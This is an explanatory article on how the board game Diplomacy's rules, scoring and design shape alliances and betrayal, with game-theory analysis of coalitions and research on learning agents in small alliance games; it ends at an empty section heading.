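# Cooperation and alliances in the board game Diplomacy, and what they demand of AI players

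## The rules that make each power need others

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Each player runs one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Allan Calhamer, an American law student at Harvard, completed the game in 1954. The major companies turned it down, so in 1959 he paid for the first 500 sets himself. People have since played it face to face, by post, by e-mail and on websites. Computer scientists have been writing programs to play it since the 1980s, but for a long time those programs were weak. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that success depends on coordinating with other players as much as on tactics.

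Only one player can win the game outright, but a player whom nobody helps rarely gets far. The current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), says that a player needs help from others to survive but must eventually stand alone to win. Research papers on Diplomacy programs differ on how necessary that help is. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) says the game is designed so that no player can win alone. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) calls cooperation "almost essential", and *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) says only that victory without help is unlikely. The milder wordings are accurate, because no rule obliges anyone to cooperate and a player could in principle win alone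 while the six opponents were busy ruining one another. A few simple rules combine to make this rare.

### The board, the talk and the orders

The map has 75 provinces, some land and some sea. Of these, 34 are supply centres, and a power may keep one unit (an army or a fleet) for each centre it owns. Russia starts with four centres and four units, and every other power starts with three of each. The other twelve centres start neutral. Players get their countries at random, which is the only luck in the game.

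Each game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. Ownership of centres changes only after Fall. A power gains a centre if one of its units occupies it when the Fall turn ends, and keeps it after the unit leaves, until another power's unit ends a Fall turn there. Then the players adjust their forces. A power with more centres than units may build new units, but only in vacant home centres (the ones it started with) that it still owns. A power with fewer centres than units must remove the surplus units, and a power with no centres is out of the game.

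Each turn begins with negotiation, which lasts half an hour on the first turn and a quarter of an hour on later ones. Players talk in groups of two or three and may say anything. They can plan a joint attack, pass on what somebody else told them, threaten or lie. They can put an agreement in writing, but no agreement is binding. Players then secretly write an order for each of their units, and everyone reveals their orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water.

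All players reveal their orders at the same time, so a player must decide whether to act on a promise before seeing whether it was kept. In an example from the rulebook, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army in Prussia is about to leave. Germany orders its army in Berlin to Prussia and its fleet in Kiel to Berlin. But Russia has ordered its army to hold, so the German army stays in Berlin and blocks the fleet, and Germany has wasted the turn.

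An alliance in Diplomacy is only an understanding between powers to coordinate their orders or leave each other alone. The rules don't penalize a surprise attack on an ally, which players call a stab.

### What one unit cannot do

All units are equally strong and a province has room for only one, so a single unit can never push out another that stays where it is. The attacker needs support from another unit, which gives up its own move for the turn to add its strength to the attack.

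Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and wants Munich, a neighbouring German home centre where a German army is holding. If the French army moves in alone, the count is 1 against 1 and the attack fails. If Italy orders an army in Tyrolia, which also borders Munich, to support the French move, the count becomes 2 against 1. The French army then enters Munich, and the German army has to retreat or disband. But if Germany also orders an army in, say, Ruhr or Silesia to support Munich, the count is 2 against 2, and the attack fails because a tie favours the army already there.

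Italy's army spends a turn standing still so that France can take the centre. Italy presumably wants something in return, now or later, and France can only promise it. France also takes a risk, because the support counts only if Italy's order names the exact move France makes. Italy could instead send the Tyrolian army into Munich itself, in which case the French and Italian armies block each other and the German army stays there, or it could support the German army, so that France attacks with a strength of 1 against 2. France finds out what Italy ordered only when the players read the orders aloud.

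A fourth power can stop the attack. An attack on a supporting unit cuts its support even if the attack fails, so an Austrian army that moves from Vienna against Tyrolia reduces France's attack on Munich to 1 against 1. Germany cannot get the same result by ordering the army in Munich to attack Tyrolia, because an attack from the province under assault cuts support only if it drives the supporting unit out.

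Another power's help can also decide a defence, as in an example from Anthony and colleagues. France orders an army from Paris into empty Burgundy, Germany orders one there from Munich, and neither army enters. If France adds support from Marseilles, it wins the province by 2 to 1, and Germany's army in Munich cannot prevent this. An Italian army in Piedmont can stop France by attacking Marseilles, which cancels the French support and leaves Burgundy empty.

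A player also cannot refuse another power's support, so a rival can use it to disrupt that player's plans. In another of the rulebook's examples, Austria orders two of its own armies into Budapest so that they will block each other and keep the province empty. A Russian army supports one of them, and that army moves in against Austria's wishes.

A power can also support its own attacks. A French army in Ruhr could support the attack on Munich as well as an Italian army in Tyrolia could, and large powers do fight this way. Early in the game, though, a player has only three or four units, and sending two to one province leaves a border open somewhere else. *Introduction to Diplomacy* (Calhamer, 1975) counts the borders between powers once they have absorbed the neutral centres in any fairly typical way. Turkey has two neighbours; England, France and Italy have three each; Russia and Austria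 have four each; and Germany has five. Calhamer also observed that the powers with more neighbours tend to be weaker. Germany's five neighbours start with sixteen units between them, against Germany's three. A German player who tried to guard every border would have no units left to attack with, and still would not hold the borders. Most powers therefore depend on a neighbour agreeing to stay away, even before anyone lends them a unit.

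### Counting to eighteen

A power wins outright when it owns 18 of the 34 centres, a bare majority. Players call this a solo. (The rulebook also lets a group agree on a limit of turns or hours beforehand, in which case whoever has the most centres at the end wins.)

The neutral centres alone are not enough for a solo win. A power that started with three centres and collected all twelve neutral ones would have 15, and Russia, which starts with four, would have 16. Every solo win therefore includes centres that belonged to a rival. In practice the fighting starts much sooner, because the seven powers share the neutral centres, which brings them to an average total of about five each. After that, a power can grow only by taking centres from another.

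Each capture also shifts the balance by two units, since the loser has to remove one and the winner may build one. Calhamer gives the example of two neighbours, one with five units and the other with four. If the larger takes a single centre from the smaller, the ratio becomes 6 to 3, and it can then send two units against each one that remains. He therefore advised players to stab only when the attack will overwhelm the victim, and to time it so that the captures come in Fall, when they count. A player who trusts an ally risks more than one province, since a good stab can leave the victim too weak to hit back.

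The same arithmetic looks different near the end of the game. Calhamer worked out how many units a leader has for each centre it still needs:

| Leader's units | Centres still needed | Units per centre needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 2 | 8.0 |
| 17 | 1 | 17.0 |

A leader with 17 centres needs only one more to win and can mass its units wherever the defence looks thin. But its enemies hold the other 17 centres and can have 17 units of their own. If they act together, they can match the leader's numbers, and the leader may not be able to bring all its units to bear on a narrow front. Some arrangements of units, called stalemate lines, can hold against any attack from the other side. If the enemies keep fighting one another, the leader will probably capture its last centre. Much of the late game depends on whether players who have spent hours attacking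 each other can stop in time.

Calhamer chose 18 for a related reason. In his 1974 essay *Objectives Other Than Winning*, he explained that he assumed 18 units facing a disunited 16 could generally go on to conquer the whole board, so there was no need to play it out. Critics pointed to positions in which the 16 could hold on, but he thought such cases too rare to matter and said the game needed a hard and fast definition of victory. He would have preferred a lower number, such as 16 or 12, but feared that players could upset a lower target too easily by threatening to throw the game to somebody.

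The 18 centres needed to win are especially awkward for allies. Two powers that hold 18 centres between them have more than all the others combined, and may capture the whole board if they stay loyal to each other. If they then divide it evenly, each has 17 centres and can gain an eighteenth only by taking it from its partner.

Grantland's *The Board Game of the Alpha Nerds* describes how something similar decided the 2014 world championship. Thomas Haver, playing Russia, had allied with Chris Brand's Turkey from the start of a game that lasted more than eight hours. They were about to share the result when Haver saw that he could reach 18 centres on the next move. He took centres from Brand and others, and the solo won him the title. Haver had a reputation for never stabbing an ally, and he said afterwards that this had made the stab possible.

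### Where the design came from

The pressure to combine against a leader was part of Calhamer's plan from the beginning. In 1945 he read a magazine article about Europe from 1815 to 1914, which argued that several great powers of roughly equal strength keep the peace because the rest can unite against any one that turns aggressive. He thought this was a good basis for a game and did not much care whether it was true of the world. He and a friend tried to build one, but with only two people they found no way to simulate a third party.

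Calhamer found the element his design lacked in Hearts, a card game in which each player competes alone. He recalled in *The Invention of Diplomacy* (1974) that he and his friends noticed Hearts was best when everyone else cooperated against the current leader. The lead then changed hands more often, and more players had a chance of winning. They also ruled that if two players tied for the lead at the end, everybody shared in the tie. This gave players who were hopelessly behind a reason to keep fighting, because they could still try to pull the leader back level with someone. Players who had not grasped the idea tended to protect their own score or play for second place, which made the game less competitive and hurt their own chances.

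Players in Hearts could not talk one another into stopping the leader, so Calhamer added negotiation to Diplomacy. A player who lost because someone else had not helped stop the leader could still complain about that person's play, but would also have to admit failing to persuade them. Calhamer based the support order on a maxim he attributed to Napoleon, about uniting to fight and separating to live. The limit of one unit per province forces units to spread out, and support lets them combine their strength at a single point.

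Calhamer said the freedom to break promises, which the game is best known for, came up "almost incidentally". He thought it was realistic and that nothing else would work. Some players wanted a class of alliance that the rules would enforce. In *A Dozen Years of "Diplomacy"*, written in 1966, Calhamer reported hearing that a group in California had tried this. They spent the whole game arguing over whether somebody had violated an alliance, and put a good deal of effort into tricking each other into agreements they did not intend. This is a second-hand story about one group, told by a designer who already disliked the idea. Still, if the rules enforce promises, players will fight over what the promises meant. Calhamer preferred that players learn to devise alliances likely to hold without enforcement.

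### With talk and without

Players call communication "press", and most of the early research on Diplomacy programs left it out. In full-press games, players negotiate freely and in private. In no-press games, also known as Gunboat, they send no messages. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) also lists public press, a variant without private messages.

Players in a no-press game can still cooperate, though it takes more guesswork. In the Munich example, Italy's support is worthless unless France makes exactly the move that Italy names, and without messages Italy has to guess that move. If it guesses wrong, its army wastes a turn. *No Press Diplomacy* points out that orders can also serve as signals. Since support needs no consent, a player can support a neighbour's unit unasked and hope that the neighbour understands the signal.

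### What a draw is worth

A game can also end in a draw if every surviving player agrees to one. Draws are common among experienced players because they often stop the leader from reaching 18 centres. All survivors share a draw equally under the rulebook, however many centres they own.

Some players thought equal shares in a draw were unfair to the large powers. Calhamer answered that a draw needs everyone's consent, so a large power that objects to sharing with a tiny one can refuse and try to eliminate it first. If it cannot, the tiny power must have some advantage, perhaps a strong position or a protector. He also argued that an equal share gives the smallest powers a reason to keep fighting, and that without them the leader might win. But he warned that people will play for draws from the start if draws are worth too much, and that nobody will bother to unite against the leader if they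 are worth too little.

Clubs and websites that rank players have to turn results into points, and they mostly use one of two rules. Under both, a solo takes everything. Under draw-size scoring, the survivors of a draw split the points equally, as in the rulebook. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a larger power gets a larger share. If $C_i$ is the number of centres that power $i$ owns at the end, its score is

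$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

that is, its own count squared, divided by the total of everybody's squared counts.

A postal game that Calhamer described makes the difference plain. Three powers were left, with 17, 11 and 6 centres. The two smaller ones joined forces, held off the leader and got their three-way draw. Under draw-size scoring each of the three would receive a third of the points. The squares are 289, 121 and 36, which add up to 446, so under sum-of-squares scoring the shares would be about 65%, 27% and 8%. (Points in simple proportion to centres, a method that *No Press Diplomacy* mentions, would give 50%, 32% and 18%.)

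Both smaller powers would get nothing if the leader won, so under either rule they have reason to cooperate. But the two rules reward betrayal differently. With draw-size scoring, the power on 11 gains nothing by taking one centre from its partner, though it would raise its share from a third to a half if it could eliminate the partner and still stop the leader from winning. With sum-of-squares scoring, taking a single centre raises its share from 27% to 31%. The leader has less to gain from a solo under sum-of-squares scoring, where it would add 35 percentage points to a 65% share, than under draw-size scoring, where it would add 67 to an equal third.

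One player complained in *Moderate scoring systems*, a thread on the webDiplomacy forum, that in a sum-of-squares game powers with one or two centres have almost no scoring incentive to fight for survival, while strong powers squabble over centres of no strategic value. The complaint reflects the player's impression of a first game under that rule, but the formula supports it. In a draw at 17, 16 and 1 centres, the smallest power would collect about 0.2% of the points.

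On webDiplomacy the points come from a pot that the players fill with bets at the start, and *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) notes that both rules only divide this pot. With seven players the average share is always one seventh, or 14.3%, the usual baseline for judging whether a program plays better than its opponents. A game with a fixed total is a constant-sum game, though researchers generally use the equivalent term "zero-sum". *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) calls Diplomacy zero-sum and also says that players must negotiate coalitions. Coalitions are possible in a zero-sum game because the total is fixed only for all seven players together, so France and Italy can both gain if Germany loses.

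## What game theory says about alliances when only one player can win

Allies in a constant-sum game can gain only at another player's expense. Two players on their own therefore have nothing to cooperate about, as *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) notes before setting such games aside. According to *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026), the idea that a third player changes this goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory as a field.

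### Gaining at a third player's expense

A player can sometimes benefit even from giving resources away for nothing in return. Shah, Paarporn and Marden (2024), in *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games*, study two players who each fight the same adversary on a separate front. In their main example, Player 1 has a budget of 0.5 and fights for prizes worth 1, while Player 2 has a budget of 1.5 and fights for prizes worth 1.2. The adversary has a budget of 1 to divide between the fronts, and each prize goes to whoever commits more to it. To keep the mathematics manageable, the players need to stay within their budgets only on average. The prizes always add up to 2.2, so this is a constant-sum game with three players.

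Suppose Player 2 hands 0.2 of its budget to Player 1 before the fighting starts, and the adversary sees this and responds as well as it can. The formulas in the paper give these expected winnings:

| | Adversary's budget against Player 1 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 0.791 | 0.316 | 1.116 | 0.768 |
| Player 2 gives 0.2 | 0.871 | 0.402 | 1.140 | 0.658 |

Player 2 wins more after the gift despite having a smaller budget. The gift makes Player 1 a harder opponent, so the adversary moves some of its budget from Player 2's front to Player 1's. In this example, both players can gain even if only slightly more than half of the gift arrives, but not if exactly half does.

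Italy makes a comparable gift when its army supports a French attack, because that army gives up its own move. But Shah's two players never fight each other, so Player 1 cannot use the gift against Player 2. In Diplomacy, the French army that Italy helps into Munich may be in Tyrolia a year later, threatening Venice.

### Why no strategy is safe against two opponents

Programs for chess, Go and poker could ignore cooperation because two-player constant-sum games have a special property. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. This is the minimax theorem. Write $x$ and $y$ for the two players' mixed strategies (the probabilities with which they choose among their moves) and $A$ for the table of the first player's payoffs. Then

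$$\max_x \min_y x^{T}Ay = \min_y \max_x x^{T}Ay = V$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, the most the first player can guarantee on average equals the least to which the second player can hold the first, so neither player needs to know anything about the other to secure that result. For example, someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability will break even on average against any opponent.

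*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game called Odd One Out to show how this breaks down with three players. The players compete for one point by each picking 0 or 1. A player whose choice differs from the other two takes the whole point. If all three choose the same number, they get a third each.

If everybody tosses a coin, each player expects a third of a point, and nobody can improve on that by changing strategy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee a player any points if the other two cooperate. If two players agree that one will choose 0 and the other 1, the third always matches one of them, so is never the odd one out and scores nothing. The partners win the whole point every time, and they can share it equally by swapping roles.

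Each player's guaranteed result in Odd One Out is therefore zero, although the three players' results always add up to one point. In a two-player game the guarantees would add up to the total, but here how the point is divided depends entirely on who works with whom. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the minimax theorem has no general counterpart beyond two players, although mathematicians have found versions for restricted classes of games. A Diplomacy program can compute an equilibrium, follow it perfectly, and still lose to opponents who coordinate against it.

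### Three players and one prize

Von Neumann and Morgenstern got around this by treating each possible alliance as one player. If three of the seven powers act together and the other four do the same, the game has two sides again, and the minimax theorem gives the amount that each side can secure. They called the resulting list of values the characteristic function, which Damiani (2026) describes in *Looking for "a Genuine Science of Politics"*. It assigns a number $v(S)$ to every possible group $S$, but it does not determine which groups will form or how the members will divide their winnings.

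The simplest interesting case is the three-player majority game, which von Neumann and Morgenstern analysed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In its usual modern form, three players have one unit to divide, and any two of them can decide how to divide it. One player alone can secure nothing, so $v(S)$, the amount a coalition $S$ can guarantee itself, is 1 if $S$ has two or three players and 0 if it has one.

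Suppose A and B agree to take half each, leaving C with nothing. C offers A 0.6 to switch sides and keeps 0.4, so both gain from the new deal. B now has nothing and offers C an even split, which is better for C than the 0.4 from the deal with A. A, who left B for an extra 0.1, now has nothing and has to start making offers.

A different opening deal would not have helped. A division is safe only if no group can do better by itself, and game theorists call the set of such divisions the core. For a division $x_1, x_2, x_3$ to be in the core of this game, every pair must already have at least the one unit it could take:

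$$x_1+x_2\ge 1,\qquad x_1+x_3\ge 1,\qquad x_2+x_3\ge 1$$

Adding the three conditions counts each player's share twice, so $2(x_1+x_2+x_3)\ge 3$ and the total would have to be at least 1.5. There is only 1 to share, so the core is empty. For example, an equal three-way split fails because any two players can drop the third and take half each.

The instability depends on how much a pair can take. Suppose all three players together can still secure 1, but a pair can secure only a smaller amount $\alpha$. The same addition shows that a safe division exists only if $3\alpha/2\le 1$, that is, if a pair can secure no more than two thirds. People have a reason to stay together when the whole group produces much more than any part of it could, but a constant-sum game offers no such surplus.

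The core is empty in every constant-sum game where players can gain by forming alliances. Suppose some division were in the core, so that no group could do better by leaving. Every group would then have at least what it could secure on its own, and so would the players outside it. In a constant-sum game, those two secured amounts add up to the whole total, so each side must have exactly what it could secure. This is also true of single players, so a group could secure only the sum of what its members could secure alone, and nobody would gain by joining it.

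Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought players could still have a pattern to follow. When C offers A 0.6 in the earlier example, A can work out that accepting would leave B and C with less than half each, and that they could then desert A for an even split. If everyone reasons this way, an equal division between two players may last even though a better offer is always available. The theory does not predict which two players will share, and it allows other patterns, including one in which the third player gets a fixed amount below half and the other two divide the rest however they like. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted each pattern as a "standard of behavior" that a community of players might settle into. Two Diplomacy clubs with the same rules could therefore have different habits of alliance without either club playing badly.

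### How large a winning alliance should be

The American political scientist William Riker tried to get firmer predictions from this theory in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). According to his size principle, which Damiani quotes, "only minimum winning coalitions occur" in a zero-sum game where players are rational, have perfect information and can make side payments to one another. The winners' money comes from the losers, so each unnecessary partner leaves less money to divide among more people.

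Damiani's *The Development of Positive Political Theory* (2026) gives an example that Riker's critics and defenders used, in which any three of five players form a majority.

| Size of the winning coalition | Total won | Each winner gets | Each loser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | no losers |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | −20 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | −15 |

Three members of a four-player coalition can double their winnings, from 5 to 10 each, by expelling the fourth. In 1971 Robert Butterworth objected that the fourth player, who would fall from +5 to −15, would do better to pay the others to be allowed to stay. If that player paid each of them 6, the payoffs would be 11, 11, 11 and −13. All four would be better off than after the expulsion, and the coalition would be larger than Riker's principle permits.

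Riker replied that Butterworth's arrangement amounts to giving three players 33 when three players are worth 30 under the rules. Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith gave a more telling answer in an unpublished 1975 paper, which required that no smaller group inside the coalition could do better by itself. Butterworth's arrangement fails that requirement because the briber and two of the bribed players have 11 + 11 − 13 = 9 between them, but could have 30 as a coalition of three. So the briber can always find two bribed players who will drop the third.

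Riker's principle therefore holds only in a weaker form than he gave it. In *On the Size of Winning Coalitions* (1974), Shepsle had already pointed out that neither Riker nor Butterworth had based the argument on a definite solution of the game. He concluded that winning coalitions tend to shrink towards the minimum size, but that the theory does not imply they will stay there.

Riker expected coalitions to be larger than necessary when players lack information. He imagined 101 voters, with two loyal blocs of 48 and five independents. A bloc needs three independents to win, but if it cannot tell who has accepted the other side's money, it may prefer to make offers to four or five. Damiani finds the argument incomplete because Riker does not explain why the bloc wouldn't make better offers to just three. The idea still suits Diplomacy, because players write their orders secretly and an alliance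 with exactly enough units to succeed will fail if one partner was lying.

### A prize that nobody can divide

Diplomacy is most like the majority game when it ends in a draw. Under draw-size scoring, each extra survivor lowers the other survivors' scores, just as an unnecessary partner reduces the other coalition members' shares in Riker's theory.

A winning coalition in Riker's theory shares a sum among its members, but a solo victory in Diplomacy belongs to one power, and the rules give that power no way to compensate its helpers.

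Bidding for allies also works differently in Diplomacy. In the majority game, C could offer A 0.6 of the prize because the players can divide it as they please. Draw-size scoring fixes the shares, so a Diplomacy player cannot offer an ally 60% of a two-way draw. Players instead offer centres, support and promises to stay away from a border, which affect the result only indirectly. Sum-of-squares scoring brings the bidding a little closer to the majority game's, because a player who lets an ally take a centre also hands over part of the final score.

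The older theory assumes that a coalition will carry out whatever its members agree. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) drops that assumption. It models a group in which some members can band together to remove others, and nobody can make a binding promise not to do so again. A ruling coalition must be strong enough to defeat its rivals, and *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (2007) adds that it must also be safe from groups of its own members.

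They show that under majority rule a coalition of three can be stable, but a coalition of two almost never is, because the stronger member can remove the weaker unless their strengths are exactly equal. If three people have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, any two can remove the third, but the stronger of those two can then remove the other. The weaker member of each possible pair foresees this and refuses to join, so all three stay.

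This fits what happens to a Diplomacy alliance that succeeds too well. At the 2014 world championship, Thomas Haver's Russia and Chris Brand's Turkey were each protected by the other's need for an ally while they had enemies left to fight. They lost that protection once they had beaten those enemies. The fit is imperfect because strength in the model is fixed and decides every contest. A Diplomacy power grows with each capture, and a weaker power in a good position may hold out for the rest of the game. Even when two allies are equal at 17 centres each, either can still win by guessing right about a single province.

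### The alliance dilemma

The models so far describe what each group of players could gain. An individual player has the narrower problem of deciding whether to trust a given neighbour on a given turn. Hughes and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind formally defined this problem.

They begin with two players who can each cooperate or defect. There are four possible payoffs. $R$ is what each gets if both cooperate, and $P$ is what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the player who cooperated gets $S$. The situation is a social dilemma if all of these hold:

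- $R>P$, so both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- $R>S$, so cooperating is better when the other player does it too.
- Either $T>R$, which they call greed, or $P>S$, which they call fear.

A player can defect out of greed, to exploit a partner who cooperates, or out of fear of being exploited. If $2R>T+S$ as well, the dilemma is strict, meaning that the two players do better by both cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

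An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma between two players inside a larger zero-sum game. Hughes and colleagues identify one by fixing everyone else's strategies and examining the game that remains for the pair. Two Diplomacy neighbours deciding whether to leave their shared border empty are in much this position, provided the other five powers don't change their strategies. If both leave it empty, both free armies to use against others (payoff $R$). If neither does, both waste units guarding it ($P$). If one leaves the border empty and the other attacks across it, the first gets $S$ and the attacker gets $T$.

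To see how common alliance dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with three players and two actions each. In each game, one player was stubborn, meaning that they chose the first action with a fixed probability. The researchers tried eleven probabilities from 0 to 1. In 54% of the games, at least one of these probabilities left the other two players in an alliance dilemma, and 12% of those dilemmas were strict. Dilemmas appeared more often when the stubborn player was more predictable. The results show that alliance dilemmas can arise without being designed into a game. They don't estimate how often Diplomacy players face the problem, because the games were very small and symmetrical, and a game counted even if only one of the eleven probabilities produced a dilemma.

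Odd One Out contains one, and so does a companion game called Matching. In Matching, a player whose choice differs from the other two gets nothing, and the other two get half a point each. If all three agree, they get a third each. If the stubborn player always chooses 0, the other two do best in Matching by both choosing 1, which leaves the stubborn player with nothing. In Odd One Out, cooperation means choosing 0, so that the stubborn player is not the only one who chose it.

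| | $R$: both cooperate | $S$: cooperates alone | $T$: defects alone | $P$: both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Odd One Out | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Matching, the obstacle to cooperation is fear, because a player who chooses 1 alone gets nothing. Defecting brings no extra gain, since $T$ is no higher than $R$. In Odd One Out, the obstacle is greed, because a player can gain the whole point by defecting alone, while being exploited brings no extra loss.

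Hughes and colleagues then let two simple learning programs play against the stubborn player. Each learner repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of its actions to raise its own payoff. In Matching, unless they started at the ideal solution, both learners drifted towards copying the stubborn player and got a third of the point each instead of half. In Odd One Out, they tended towards never matching the stubborn player, who then won the whole point every time. Small differences in starting position or learning speed could lead them to a different outcome.

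The pair could have done much better in Odd One Out. Suppose each matches the stubborn player with probability $p$, independently of the other. Both match with probability $p^2$, and then they have 2/3 of a point between them. Exactly one of them matches with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the one who doesn't match wins the point. Their joint payoff is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}p^2+2p(1-p)$$

which is highest at $p=3/4$. The pair then gets 3/4 of a point, or 3/8 each. That is already more than the third that everyone would get if all three agreed. With a way to talk they could arrange for exactly one of them to match each time and get 1/2 each, but whoever matched would have to trust the other to return the favour.

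### Trading chips with and without contracts

Hughes and colleagues also built a longer game, Gifting, in which trust has to last for more than one move. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one chip of their own colour to another player or discard it. When no player has any chips of their own colour left, the player with the most chips wins one point, or shares it if there is a tie.

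If nobody gives a chip away, all three players finish with no chips and get a third of a point each. Two players who exchange chips can shut out the third player and get half a point each. But a player who gives a chip loses it and helps a rival, so each would like to receive a chip and then give nothing back.

Three programs that learned independently did not find the trade. They began by giving and discarding more or less at random, but stopped giving as training went on, and the result was always a three-way draw. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one learner with a simple program that copied whatever the first learner did. The first learner discovered that its gifts were returned, kept giving, and reached a two-way draw with its imitator.

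Contracts also solved the problem. On each turn, every player could propose a partner and an action for each of them to take. If two players' proposals matched, the software forced both to carry them out. Two learners with access to contracts consistently shut out a third that had no access. When all three had access, they competed to be one of the two who signed, and their rewards fluctuated during training. This is expected from the majority game, where the player left out always has a reason to make an offer. Across 50 games played after training, players who had signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

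In a milder version, players could break contracts but were punished for it. A player who signed had six turns to deliver and lost one point for failing, as much as an outright win is worth. Early in training the learners acted at random, so they often broke contracts and were penalized, and could easily learn never to sign. Hughes and colleagues had to force some signatures during training before the learners discovered that they could keep a contract. The learners first signed agreements to throw chips away, and later agreements to exchange them. They still gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because partners sometimes defaulted.

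These results are good evidence that agents that learn from their own rewards can miss a beneficial alliance, even in a simple game. They are weaker evidence about what makes alliances work in Diplomacy, because both kinds of contract rely on an enforcer outside the game, which Diplomacy lacks. A program that makes agreements in Diplomacy has to respond to breaches with its own units.

### Whether the last betrayal spoils the first turn

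Players know that the game Gifting always ends after fifteen turns. Whoever moves last has no selfish reason to give a chip away, so earlier players can't count on that player to repay them. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first, so nobody gives anything. This reasoning, called backward induction, explains why constant discarding is an equilibrium at every point of the game. The independent learners also ended up constantly discarding, though they got there by trial and error.

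Backward induction seems to threaten every alliance in Diplomacy. Only one player can win, so two allies know that one must eventually stab the other. If a stab is certain on the last turn, staying loyal on the turn before gains nothing, so each ally should stab then instead. Repeating this reasoning for each earlier turn leads back to the opening, where all seven players attack their neighbours.

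Reasoning back from the end of the game rules out cooperation only if a stab is the better move on every turn, even ignoring the future. Defection is always better in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma with both greed and fear, but a stab in Diplomacy often isn't. An ally's armies may be too far away to reach anything worth taking, or the two allies may face a third power that would overrun them both if they fought each other. On such turns loyalty is the better move even without a promise about the future. The backward reasoning therefore stops at the last turn on which a stab would gain nothing. Before that turn two allies may cooperate, although each should watch for the moment when a stab becomes worthwhile.

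Players can cooperate until near the known end of a repeated dilemma, even if every round is the same, provided a round has more than one stable outcome, meaning one where neither player gains by changing their choice alone. Suppose two players get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the victim 0. Add a third option that gives them 1/2 each if both choose it and nothing if only one does. They can then agree to cooperate until the last three rounds and defect in those. If anyone defects sooner, both switch to the third option for good. A player who defects early gains 1 in that round but loses at least 1.5 afterward, because each of the final three rounds now gives 1/2 instead of 1. The threat is credible because if one player chooses the third option, the other does best by choosing it too.

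Diplomacy has something like this third option. A player ruined by an ally will score nothing no matter who wins, so they lose nothing by helping someone other than the traitor. When Calhamer set the winning total, he worried about threats to throw the game. The threat is most believable from a player with no hope left, because one who could still get into a draw would have to give up a share of it to take revenge.

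Diplomacy players usually don't know in advance when the game will end, unless they have agreed on a time limit. Martin Shubik, a game theorist who reviewed Riker's manuscript for the publisher, thought the uncertain length of political dealings mattered more than whether they were zero-sum. According to Damiani, Shubik thought the zero-sum description fit only a limited stretch of those dealings.

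A standard calculation shows what uncertainty does. Let $\delta$ be the probability that there will be another round, and suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Cooperation gives $R$ in each round. Defection gives $T$ once and $P$ from then on. Cooperation is at least as good if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ T+\frac{\delta P}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

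With the payoffs of 4, 3 and 1 from the last example, a one-in-three chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation. Backward induction doesn't apply because there is no known last round to reason back from.

A successful stab in Diplomacy changes these numbers, because the formula assumes that the victim can still retaliate and hold the traitor to a low $P$. If the stab takes enough centres, the victim can do very little, and the traitor's later turns may be as good as they would have been inside the alliance. $P$ then rises to the level of $R$, the required $\delta$ reaches 1, and no prospect of future dealings will protect the alliance. Since repeated play protects only allies who can still hurt each other, Calhamer's advice to stab only when the attack will overwhelm the victim amounts to waiting until the victim will be unable to retaliate.

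Finally, it isn't true that one ally must betray the other, because they can agree to a draw. Suppose an ally would receive a share $d$ of the draw now on offer. A stab would lead to a solo with probability $s$, and if it failed the traitor could expect a share $f$. The stab is worth trying when

$$s+(1-s)f>d,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s>\frac{d-f}{1-f}$$

If a failed stab leaves the traitor with nothing, so that $f=0$, the chance of success simply has to be greater than the share being given up:

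| Draw on offer | Share given up | Chance of a solo needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two survivors, draw-size scoring | 1/2 | over 50% |
| Three survivors, draw-size scoring | 1/3 | over 33% |
| Leader with 17 centres against 11 and 6, sum-of-squares scoring | 65% | over 65% |
| Draws worth nothing | 0 | any chance at all |

The last row describes players who care only about winning outright. If two of them ally, either will turn on the other as soon as it sees a chance to win solo, although they may need each other to reach that point.

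A traitor whose stab fails can still share in the draw. If the other survivors can hold their line but cannot push the traitor back, they may have to accept the same draw they would have accepted before the stab. Then $f$ equals $d$, the required chance of success falls to zero, and the traitor might as well try. A draw therefore protects an alliance best when a failed stab would exclude the traitor from the draw.

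## How rivals combine to stop a leader

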